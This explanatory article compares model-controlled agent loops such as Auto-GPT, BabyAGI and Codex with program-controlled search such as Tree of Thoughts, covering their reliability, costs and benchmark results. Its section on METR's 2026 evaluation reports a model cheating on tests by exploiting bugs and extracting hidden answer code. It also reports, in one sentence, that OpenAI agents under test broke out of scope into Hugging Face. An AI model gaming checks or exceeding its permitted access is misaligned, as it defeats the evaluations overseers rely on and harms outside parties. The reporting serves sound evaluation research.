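# Language-model agents that run their own loop and search algorithms that call a language model: control, reliability and failure

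## What it means for a model or a program to be in control

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and continues it. One continuation is often enough to answer a question, but a longer problem, such as repairing a piece of software, takes a series of steps. Something has to determine which step comes next, when to abandon an approach and when to stop. Under *model control*, the model's output determines this, as in Auto-GPT, an early program that let a model run its own loop. Under *program control*, ordinary code determines it and calls the model only for the content of a step, as in Tree of Thoughts, a search program that has the model propose and rate steps.

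### One call to a model

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking at random, in proportion to the probabilities, is called *sampling*. It is the usual reason two identical calls give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

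A language model often returns different texts for the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment that sent one large model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City". The texts differed because computers add numbers of limited precision, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and a server changes that order depending on how many requests it is handling at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts differ from then on. When Thinking Machines fixed the order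 of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical, but its version ran noticeably slower. Someone who rents a model over the internet can't control how the server orders its additions, and so can't count on reproducing a run exactly.

The *context window* is the limited amount of text a model can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Nothing carries over to the next call automatically, so if step 12 depends on step 3, a program has to include step 3 in the model's input again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appends every reply and every result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds, so once the text passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

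Much of a model's output is intermediate work. A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes, in one continuous sequence, before its answer. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) objects that such a chain is linear, with the model committing to each step as it writes it and an early error carrying through to the end. The objection applies less to *reasoning models*, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains that include checks and changes of approach, although each of those chains is still a single sequence of text.

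### Search on a small tree

The terms for describing program control come from a much older field, and a toy puzzle is enough to introduce them. The goal is to get from 2 to 13 in at most three steps, where each step either adds 3 to the current number or doubles it.

```
                  2
            /           \
          5               4
        /   \           /   \
      8      10       7       8
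     / \    /  \     / \     / \
   11  16  13  20  10  14  11  16
```

Each entry in the diagram is a *state*, a complete description of a partial solution at one moment (here, the running total and the steps so far). A *successor function* gives the states one step away, so from 5 it gives 8 and 10. A *goal test* checks whether a state solves the problem. The whole diagram is the *search tree*, and the *frontier* is the set of states that the search has generated but not yet examined.

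Search methods differ in which frontier state they examine next. Breadth-first search examines every state in a row before starting the next row, and reaches 13 on the tenth state. Depth-first search follows the left-hand branch to the bottom, through 5, 8 and 11, and goes back only when a branch is exhausted. The seventh state it examines is 13. Best-first search uses a *heuristic*, an estimate of how close a state is to the goal, and always examines the most promising state on the frontier. With distance from 13 as the estimate, it examines only four states: 2, 5, 10 and 13.

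With a target of 14, the same kind of estimate slows the search down. The path to the solution goes through 4 and 7, which look further from 14 than 5 and 10 do, so best-first search explores the entire left half of the tree before starting on the right. It reaches the solution at the fourteenth of the fifteen states, later than breadth-first search (thirteenth) or depth-first search (twelfth).

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described a problem-solving program, the General Problem Solver, in a paper for a Paris conference in June 1959, which Computers and Automation (1959) printed the following month. The program worked on "objects" and "operators", which in chess would be positions and legal moves. It checked whether a goal was worth pursuing, chose a method, carried it out and repeated the process. In one of the printed examples, a short proof in symbolic logic, the program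 tries a rule, finds that the resulting subproblem is no easier than the one it had, rejects the subproblem and takes the next rule that fits. Program-controlled backtracking of this kind predates language models by decades. Newell, Shaw and Simon also acknowledged that heuristics seldom give infallible guidance.

People had to write the General Problem Solver's operators by hand for each subject, but a language model can do that work. In Sharon's formal account of Tree of Thoughts, a *thought* is a piece of text that serves as one step, and a state is the problem statement followed by the thoughts so far. No program could list every possible successor, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows about V^ℓ thoughts of length ℓ, or 10^100 thoughts of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000. The program instead samples a handful from the model, and it may get a different handful if it samples again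 from the same state, which never happens in the number puzzle.

The model can also supply the heuristic by acting as a *judge* that rates partial solutions, and its ratings can be wrong. Sharon separates the judge from the goal test, while some earlier work on Tree of Thoughts combines them. The separation matters for reliability. If the goal test is an *exact checker*, such as a unit test or a rule of arithmetic, a poor judge wastes time, as with the target 14, or uses up the budget before the search reaches the solution. If the judge also decides what counts as solved, its mistakes lead to wrong answers. Monte Carlo tree search relies less on the judge's ratings of partial solutions, because it tries out continuations from a state and passes the results back up the tree. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, recommend it for problems where evaluation is noisy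 or comes only at the end.

### One task, two loops

Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails its tests. Under program control, a best-first search might look like this:

```
P1  frontier = [no edits yet]
P2  while frontier is not empty and calls < 200:
P3      state = take_most_promising(frontier)
P4      if tests_pass(fresh_copy(files), state): return state
P5      for edit in model("Suggest three next edits", files, state):
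P6          rating = model("How promising is this?", files, state + edit)
P7          add (state + edit, rating) to frontier
P8  return "no repair found"
```

Under model control the code is shorter:

```
M1  context = ["Repair the program so that its tests pass"]
M2  repeat:
M3      reply = model(context)
M4      if reply asks for no tool: return reply
M5      result = run_tool(reply)    # read or edit a file, run the tests
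M6      context = context + [reply, result]
```

Both programs contain a loop, but they differ in what the model's output can decide. At P3 the code compares ratings to pick which partial repair to extend, whereas at M3 whatever the model writes is the next step. The search ends when the tests pass (P4), when the budget runs out (P2) or when nothing remains to try. The M version, usually called the *agent loop*, ends when the model replies without calling a tool (M4), even if the tests fail or the model never ran them. Codex stops this way, according to Bolin.

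*Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, May 2023) named and defended the arrangement in the P lines, proposing that the program keep the state and show the model only what the current step requires. According to the paper, a developer can then test each step in isolation, instructions for one step don't interfere with those for another, a long problem no longer has to fit into one context window, and a filter can catch unwanted output as it passes through the program. However, the arrangement is less flexible, because the model has to follow the procedure in every case, and someone has to understand the right procedure beforehand.

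The worked example answered yes-or-no questions using a large set of paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. The model, OPT-175B, had no training in following instructions and was weak even for its time. When prompted to say whether a paragraph was relevant, it was right 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. So the program instead ranked paragraphs by the probability the model assigned to the question after each one, a number the model cannot access itself. With 100 paragraphs to rank, this put the right one on top 79% of the time. A best-first search then built up the reasoning step by step, with a different paragraph in the prompt at each step, and reached 66.4% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for a plain chain of thought. Program control does not explain all of that gain, because the search also gave the model evidence that the plain chain apparently lacked. The method for scoring chains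 also had to be changed. At first the program preferred the chains to which the model assigned the highest probability, which rewarded copying phrases from the paragraph and sometimes led the reasoning off the subject.

Many developers distinguish the two using terms from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang first published in December 2024. In a *workflow*, predefined code paths direct the model and its tools; in an *agent*, the model directs its own process. The word "agent" had so many meanings that the software developer Simon Willison, in a blog note with the same title, praised the post for defining it and keeping to the definition. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended tasks, where the number of steps can't be known in advance. It also warns that agents cost more and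 that their errors can compound. This advice is based on experience with customers, and the post includes no measurements to support it.

### Three things called backtracking

In the number puzzle, backtracking means returning to an earlier state to try a different step. When a language model is involved, the word can mean any of three operations with quite different effects.

A program can *restore a stored state*. When the latest edit gets a low rating, line P3 selects an older list of edits, and the next prompt contains that list and no trace of the failed edit. This keeps a bad idea from influencing later proposals, but the model may well propose the same edit again because nothing in the prompt shows that it failed. Sharon notes that models tuned to be helpful tend to collapse towards a few high-probability lines of reasoning when asked for a list of options.

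A model can *retract in text* by writing "wait, that is wrong" and trying something else. The failed attempt stays in the context window, where it takes up room, and every later token depends partly on it. This can help, since the record shows what has already failed, or it can mislead. Developers also have a financial reason to leave the record unchanged. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, because the server can reuse earlier computation only for an unchanged opening. Cutting a failed attempt out of the middle would lose the saving from that point on.

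A system can *undo actions in the world*. If line M5 has overwritten a file, the file stays overwritten even if the model writes "wait" or a program deletes the whole episode from the prompt. Something has to put the old version back. This is usually easy with files, and the P loop avoids the problem by testing every repair on a fresh copy. Sending a form or deleting a customer's record may be an *irreversible action*, one the system cannot undo. Keeping an agent inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, helps only with the actions the sandbox covers. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers Codex's own command-line tool, while tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

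### Five questions to ask of any system

Labels such as "agent" and "tree search" leave much about a system unspecified, so it is more useful to ask the same five questions about every system. The answers for the two loops above are as follows.

| Question | Program control (P) | Model control (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | Code, by comparing ratings; the model supplies the options | The model |
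| Where is the state kept? | In the program's frontier | In the context window and in the files themselves |
| Who judges progress? | The model as judge, then the tests as exact checker | The model, with test results if it asks for them |
| What does a backtrack restore? | An earlier list of edits, with the failure out of view | Nothing, unless the model reverses its own edits |
| Who decides to stop? | The tests or the budget | The model |

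Real systems rarely fit either design exactly, and the two are best understood as the ends of a range. Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a guide to the company's own software for building agents, grades systems by how much the model's output affects the flow of the program. At the lowest level, the output has no effect. At successively higher levels, it determines which of two branches to take, which function to run, and whether the loop continues. At the highest level, it can start other agents. Anthropic also describes mixed designs. In one, a model divides a job into parts and hands them to other model calls, so it chooses the subtasks within a pattern the developer fixed. In another, the code has one call draft and a second criticise, but the critic may decide whether another round is worthwhile. Even the M loop moves slightly towards program control when its developer limits the number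 of rounds, which Anthropic calls common practice. The model still decides when the work is finished, but the code stops the loop if it reaches the limit.

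## Auto-GPT and the agent loops that followed it

The program Auto-GPT made the agent loop widely known. Toran Bruce Richards uploaded it to the code-sharing site GitHub on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it ran on, according to Fortune (2023). Under the alias Significant Gravitas, he invited people on Twitter to give it any task they liked (DirectIndustry, 2023). In the project's description, he called it an experiment and warned that the newest code might often be broken. It still collected 44,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in seven days, according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), a critical post on the blog of the search-software company Jina AI.

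### One cycle of Auto-GPT

An Auto-GPT user gave the agent a name, a short description of its role and a list of goals. The program put these at the top of a long prompt, followed by rules that were the same for every task. The model was not to ask the user for help. It was to save anything important to a file immediately, because its short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words. It could use only twenty listed commands, which included searching Google, reading a web page, writing or deleting a file, running a Python program, starting another agent and sending a tweet. The "task complete" command shut the program down.

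The end of the prompt required the model to reply in JSON, a notation for labelled data that ordinary code can read. The reply had to contain a thought, the reasoning behind it, a short plan, a criticism of the model's own approach and a sentence for the user, followed by exactly one command.

Xiao shows one such step from an agent called VueGPT, which built websites with the Vue toolkit and was supposed to make a to-do list site. The model's thought was to check for a Vue update before starting, and its reasoning was that the newest version would have the latest fixes. The plan had three items, the criticism was "None", and the command was a Google search for the latest version of Vue. The program then paused, and the user could approve the command, approve a series of commands in advance, quit, or type feedback. A "continuous mode" removed the pause.

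After running the command, Auto-GPT saved a record of the step and built the next prompt. The record went into a vector database, which converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Before each call, the program looked up the stored passages closest to the current situation and added them to the prompt. In outline, the cycle looked like this:

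```
A1  prompt = role + goals + rules + commands
A2           + recent steps + similar_passages(memory)
A3  reply = model(prompt)        # thought, plan, criticism, one command
A4  wait for the user's approval, unless in continuous mode
A5  if reply.command is "task complete": stop
A6  result = run(reply.command)
A7  save (reply, result) in memory and return to A1
```

Xiao considered the database overkill, since a plain comparison with 10,000 stored passages takes less than a second and each GPT-4 call took about ten seconds. A bigger weakness is that similarity reveals little about the agent's progress. A lookup at line A2 can return five passages about Vue but omit the one recording that the agent has already checked the version.

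### BabyAGI kept the list in the program

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm in Seattle, released BabyAGI at around the same time. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023) reproduces his description of it, an infinite loop around a list of tasks:

```
B1  task = take_first(tasks)
B2  result = model(objective, task, related_results(memory))
B3  save result in memory
B4  tasks = tasks + model("What new tasks follow?", objective, result)
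B5  tasks = model("Put these in order of priority", objective, tasks)
B6  return to B1
```

The program stores the list as an ordinary data structure, so a pending task can't be lost when the context window fills up. The program also fixes the order of the operations. But the model writes and ranks the tasks, and the program takes whichever is first, so the model still determines what happens next. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, written for a popular toolkit for building such systems, says that BabyAGI can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". At line B2, the basic version only asks the model for text, so a task to book a venue would produce a paragraph about booking a venue.

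| Question | Auto-GPT | BabyAGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | The model, one command at a time | The program takes the first task from a list that the model writes and ranks |
| Where is the state kept? | In the prompt, the memory store and any files | In the task list and the memory store |
| Who judges progress? | The model, in its self-criticism | The model, when it ranks the tasks |
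| What does a backtrack restore? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who decides to stop? | The model or the user | The user |

### ReAct and the habit of reasoning before acting

Auto-GPT's reply, with its reasoning first and its command last, follows a pattern from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022). *ReAct* had a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. It added the set of all possible texts, L, to the set of possible actions, A, so that the model picks each step from A ∪ L. An action from A affects the outside world and produces an observation, while a thought from L only extends the context from c to (c, thought), which influences what the model writes next.

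In ReAct's question-answering tests, the model (Google's PaLM-540B) could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. It had a few worked examples in the prompt but no special training for the task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for the same loop without thoughts and 29.4% for chain of thought with no access to Wikipedia. On FEVER, which tests claim checking, ReAct scored highest at 60.9%, compared with 58.9% without thoughts and 56.3% for chain of thought. The gains were much larger in a household text game and a simulated shop, where ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points.

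The best results on the two question sets came from combining the loop with a vote among chains of thought, with code controlling the switch between them. For HotpotQA, the code stopped the loop after seven steps and, if there was no answer by then, took the majority answer from 21 independent chains of thought, which raised the score to 35.1%. For FEVER, it worked better to start with the chains of thought and run the loop only if no answer got at least half of the votes, which gave a score of 64.6%.

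Researchers disagree about why ReAct succeeded. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested variants of the prompt in the household game and found that OpenAI's models did significantly better when the examples did not interleave reasoning with actions. Performance also held steady or improved when the guidance in the examples was weak or irrelevant. The examples may therefore have helped for some reason other than the quality of their reasoning. These results weaken the case for the thoughts, but not for a loop in which the model acts and reads the result, because all the variants used that loop.

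### Why the early loops failed

Users soon reported that Auto-GPT got stuck repeating itself, in some cases for a whole night. One cause was the limited context window. The version of GPT-4 that Xiao describes could handle 8,000 tokens, which a few web pages would fill. Once the record of a finished subtask dropped out of the prompt and the memory lookup failed to retrieve it, nothing in the prompt showed that the work had been done, so the model would reasonably propose doing it again.

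Forgetting can't fully explain looping. ReAct's runs were at most seven steps long and kept every earlier step in the prompt, yet Yao and colleagues list repeated thoughts and actions as a frequent error. They counted it among the reasoning errors, which made up 47% of the failures they examined on HotpotQA. When the prompt already contains the same attempt three times, a fourth is a likely continuation. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, saw something similar when they added suggestions from a smaller trained program to Auto-GPT's prompt. In the household game, many of these suggestions were repetitive. GPT-4 mostly ignored the bad ones, but GPT-3.5 was easily misled by them, and its success rate fell from 7.5% to 3.0%. The smaller program, trained to imitate expert play, was also prone to going to the same cabinet dozens of times in a row, so looping isn't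 limited to large language models.

*Goal drift* is a different problem. It can happen even with the goals at the top of every prompt, because each new step responds mainly to the latest result. Before building a website, an agent might sensibly check for a new version of Vue, then read about what changed in that version, then about whether the changes affect some other tool. Each step follows from the one before, but nothing measures whether the site is getting closer to completion. BabyAGI is especially prone to this because line B4 asks for new tasks after every result, so the list can grow faster than the program works through it.

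Neither program saved a state that it could return to. The memory held descriptions of past steps but no copies of the files or web pages as they were at the time. If Auto-GPT overwrote a good draft with a worse one, the model could recover the good draft only by detecting the mistake and rewriting the text from whatever was still in the prompt.

Neither program had a reliable test for whether it had finished. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Auto-GPT running on Anthropic's Claude completed 79% of the household games, but only 10% of those completions were correct. The imitation-trained program got every completed game right because it received a signal from the game when it succeeded, while Auto-GPT apparently had to rely on the model's output to determine this.

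Every step was a paid call to the model. Xiao estimated the price of a step that fills the context window, with 6,400 tokens of prompt at $0.03 per thousand and 1,600 tokens of reply at $0.06 per thousand. That comes to $0.192 + $0.096 = $0.288, or $14.40 for a small task of 50 steps. The estimate is high, because early steps would not fill the window. Small chances of error add up over 50 steps, and users paid whether or not the agent made progress. Xiao also objected that a successful run produced nothing reusable. Someone who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again for a Thanksgiving recipe, although only the holiday had changed.

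### Results from 2023

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested Auto-GPT on 466 questions that are tedious for people but not difficult. One question is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. Each question has one short answer, which a program can check. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, Level 2 roughly five to ten, and Level 3 any number.

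| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per answer (Levels 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 and 0.15 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked tools | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 and 0.53 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 and 10.5 |

Auto-GPT's 0.4% on Level 2 is one correct answer out of 245. It was slower than the people on both levels, and on Level 2 it did worse than the same model without tools. Mialon and colleagues also describe its Level 1 result as disappointing next to GPT-4 alone, although their table shows Auto-GPT ahead there. They suspected that Auto-GPT's prompt and settings partly caused the poor results. GPT-4 with tools did much better, but the comparison isn't fair because a person chose the tools for each question, while Auto-GPT had to leave that decision, among others, to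 the model.

The design of the program around the model made a large difference. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that, on the part of GAIA whose answers are secret, GPT-4 alone scored 4% overall, Auto-GPT scored 5%, and FRIDAY, another agent built on GPT-4, scored about 24%. FRIDAY was still far behind people, who scored 91%.

Yang and colleagues tested Auto-GPT with different models in two simulated environments, WebShop and ALFWorld. WebShop is a shop with over a million real products, where the agent must buy an item matching a description. ALFWorld is a household game with instructions such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

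| Model | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation-trained program | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that Auto-GPT was more than an experiment and had potential for practical use. The results from the household game give this some support. In the shop, Auto-GPT's lead over the trained program was equivalent to less than one purchase in 50, although Auto-GPT had only 20 steps per task and the trained program had up to 100. The differences between the models are more striking. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero because it could not write its replies in the required format, and GPT-4 did about six times as well as GPT-3.5 in the household game with the same loop.

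### Would a better model make the same loop work?

In a 2023 forum thread, one participant claimed that a loop like Auto-GPT's could turn GPT-4's sparks of general intelligence into something far stronger, since human intelligence also depends on linking one thought to the next. A sceptic replied that the loop hardly matters. A model capable of causing a catastrophe could do so by itself or with the crudest of loops, the sceptic argued, and a slightly better loop would never give that capability to a model that lacked it. The sceptic thought GPT-4 was failing in the same way that GPT-3 or even GPT-2 would have, and that if larger and larger models kept failing like this, it would suggest that the whole approach was missing something. But the sceptic wasn't certain, and joked about having to admit being wrong if some silly addition to the prompt made Auto-GPT take off.

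A user of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, complained that Auto-GPT had just wasted $10 but predicted that it would be "amazing in a year or so", Analytics India Magazine reported.

That took longer than a year, but later models did not keep failing in the same way. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025)* ran two agent programs with 14 models on the 165 public GAIA questions. The best combination used Claude Opus 4 and got 64.8% right. The older GPT-4.1 got 49.7% in the same program and 50.3% in the other, so on this test changing the model made far more difference than changing the wrapper. These scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2023, because the questions are only part of the original set and their answers had been online for nearly two years, so they may have ended up in training data. Costs had also fallen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for $122, about 74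 cents per question, while Claude Opus 4 cost $666 and answered one more question correctly.

The optimists were therefore right that the loop could work with better models. The sceptic's doubts were reasonable for GPT-4, since no wrapper brought it close to human performance on GAIA. These results don't settle the argument about catastrophe, which concerned much greater abilities than answering questions with a web browser.

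### What changed

The loop has changed little since Auto-GPT, and Codex still runs essentially the same one. Most of the improvement came from the models and from what the loop feeds back to them.

GPT-4 was trained to write text, so Auto-GPT's prompt had to include instructions for acting as an agent. Developers now train models inside the loop. The model attempts a task with real tools, a checker scores the outcome, and reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to a good score more likely. This trains the decisions that the early loops got wrong, such as when to give up on an approach, as long as those decisions affect the score. Yao and colleagues had already found signs that training would help. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of four methods on two smaller PaLM models. After they trained those models on 3,000 of ReAct's own successful runs, ReAct became the best of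 the four, and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, beat every prompting method on a model almost eight times its size.

Context windows are also much longer, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a run of 50 steps may fit in full. For longer runs, a summary like the one Codex makes records past work better than a few passages chosen by similarity. But if the summary leaves something out, the agent may still repeat work or break a rule it read at the start.

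Finally, agent loops for programming get feedback from tests. Auto-GPT's commands did include writing tests and running Python files, but nothing required the model to use them, and many popular tasks, such as market research, had no test to run. A failing test contradicts a model's report that it has finished, which the model's self-criticism may not do. This feedback is probably one reason agent loops have advanced so far in software.

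### Time horizons in 2026

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the agent runs. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes.

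In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, using a loop of the ReAct type. The attempt ran into a problem with cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with this loop, and the result depends almost entirely on how the attempts count:

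| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the informative ones for a model at this level. 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. OpenAI had the right to review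 METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Even the lowest of the three values is far beyond anything Auto-GPT could do. But the cheating also shows that an exact checker, such as a test suite, is reliable only if the agent can't access it. An agent trained with reinforcement learning has practice in finding whatever earns a good score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test went outside their assigned scope and broke into Hugging Face, as OpenAI reported the following month.

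A time horizon also doesn't measure how consistent an agent is from one run to the next. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at a set of tasks. It may always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, or it may have an even chance on every attempt at every task. If each task is run eight times, the consistent agent succeeds all eight times on half of the tasks, and the erratic one on about one task in 256. Researchers distinguish these cases with a measure called pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k attempts. The better-known pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If an exact checker can throw out the failures, pass@k is the relevant figure. But an agent that issues refunds or deletes records may not get a second attempt, so pass^k is a better guide.

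Consistency doesn't guarantee quality. Yang and colleagues set the temperature close to zero and saw so little variation that they ran plain Auto-GPT only once on the shopping tasks. It failed about three quarters of them.

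## Tree of Thoughts, a search program that calls the model

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reversed Auto-GPT's arrangement by putting GPT-4 under the control of a program. It came from researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, within two months of Auto-GPT's release. The design draws directly on the work of Newell, Shaw and Simon. Shunyu Yao, the first author, was also first author of ReAct.

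### The parts of the search

To apply the method, a developer first has to decide what counts as a thought. It should be small enough for the model to produce several good and varied candidates, but large enough to judge. A single token is too small to rate, and few models could write a whole book coherently in one step. In the experiments, a thought was a line of arithmetic, one word of a crossword or a short plan for a piece of writing.

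A state is s = [x, z₁…zᵢ], where x is the problem and z₁ to zᵢ are the thoughts so far. The *thought generator*, G(p, s, k), uses the model p to produce k candidates for the next thought. It can do this in two ways:

- *Sample*: the program sends the same prompt k times and draws each candidate independently, z ~ p(z | x, z₁…zᵢ). This suits long thoughts such as paragraphs, which rarely come out the same twice.
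- *Propose*: the program asks for a list of candidates in one call. This suits short thoughts, because the model can see what it has already listed and avoid repeating it.

The judge, V(p, S), rates a set of states S, again in one of two ways:

- *Value*: the model looks at each state alone and gives it a score from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", which the code converts to a number.
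- *Vote*: the model sees several states together and picks the most promising one, s\*. The winner gets V = 1 and the others get 0. This suits tasks such as writing, where quality is hard to score on its own. But as Sharon points out, a vote only orders the states on the ballot, so the code can't use it to compare states from different parts of the tree.

The program can ask for several scores or votes and combine them, which costs more but gives a steadier rating.

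Yao and colleagues tried two search algorithms. The breadth-first version keeps the b best states at each step:

```
T1  kept = [problem]
T2  for step in 1 to T:
T3      candidates = [s + z  for s in kept  for z in G(model, s, k)]
T4      ratings = V(model, candidates)
T5      kept = the b candidates with the highest ratings
T6  return the answer written from the best state in kept
```

Unlike textbook breadth-first search, this version deletes all but b of the states in each row (line T5), which makes it a *beam search*. It never returns to a deleted state, so it does no backtracking.

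The depth-first version does backtrack:

```
D1  search(s, t):
D2      if t > T: record the answer written from s, and return
D3      for each s' in G(model, s, k), most promising first:
D4          if V(model, s') > threshold: search(s', t + 1)
```

In depth-first search, the code follows the most promising thought as far as it can. If a state's rating is at or below a threshold, the code drops everything beneath that state and tries the next thought from the parent.

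### A Game of 24, step by step

In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each thought is one equation, which replaces two of the numbers with their result, so a game always takes three thoughts. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first call to the generator might return these candidates, among others:

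| Thought | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes, (9 − 3) × 4 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

The judge's prompt doesn't include the last column. The judge tries a few combinations of the remaining numbers and returns "sure" if one of them works, "impossible" if the numbers are clearly too big or too small, and "maybe" otherwise. For 10, 13 and 13 it could easily return "maybe", because their size doesn't rule out 24. The program collects three judgments of each candidate, combines them and keeps the best five candidates.

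At the second step, the generator extends each of the five. From 4, 4 and 10, it might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, or 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10 and can't reach 24. If the judge rates these options correctly, the search keeps the first. At the third step, 4 × 6 = 24 completes the game, and the model writes out the whole solution, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

The full tree is small, with at most 3,888 endings. Four numbers form 6 pairs, and each pair allows 6 results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are 36 possible first steps. The three numbers left then allow 3 × 6 = 18 second steps, and the last two numbers allow 6 third steps, which gives 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888.

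The number of model calls depends on how many candidates the model lists each time the generator runs. The following estimate assumes eight candidates per list at the first two steps and all six possible results at the last.

| Step | States extended | Generator calls | Candidates | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 90 |
| Total | – | 11 | 78 | 234 |

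One more call to write the answer brings the total to 246 calls, about 95% of them for judging. The search looks at 78 of 4,572 possible states (36 + 648 + 3,888). Ordinary code could try all 3,888 endings in well under a second, so the game doesn't require GPT-4. It is a useful test because a wrong first step usually can't be repaired and a calculator can check the answer.

### Results in May 2023

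Yao and colleagues used 100 fairly hard games, ranked 901 to 1,000 out of 1,362 by how long people take to solve them. The results are for GPT-4 as of May 2023, before reasoning models existed.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote among 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, then up to 10 corrections | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
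| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 5 | 74% |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first equation. A chain that opens with "4 + 9" can no longer win, and it can't go back. Tree of Thoughts with b = 1 can't go back either, yet it solved 45% of the games. More than half of the improvement over a chain of thought therefore came from comparing several steps before choosing one, and the rest from keeping alternatives open.

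The comparison with the best of 100 chains favors the chains because it counts a game as solved if any of the 100 answers is correct. The method therefore needs an exact checker to pick out the correct answer. The corrections in the fourth row also relied on being told when an answer was wrong. Tree of Thoughts submitted a single answer, chosen using the model's own ratings.

Tree of Thoughts cost more than 100 chains of thought, but how much more is unclear. Yao and colleagues report $0.74 per game for Tree of Thoughts and $0.47 for the chains. At the GPT-4 prices that Xiao used for Auto-GPT, their token counts for the chains do come to $0.47. Their counts for Tree of Thoughts, 1,400 tokens read and 5,500 written, come to only $0.37, half the stated cost. The figure of 1,400 tokens read also seems too low for a search that has to describe dozens of states to the model.

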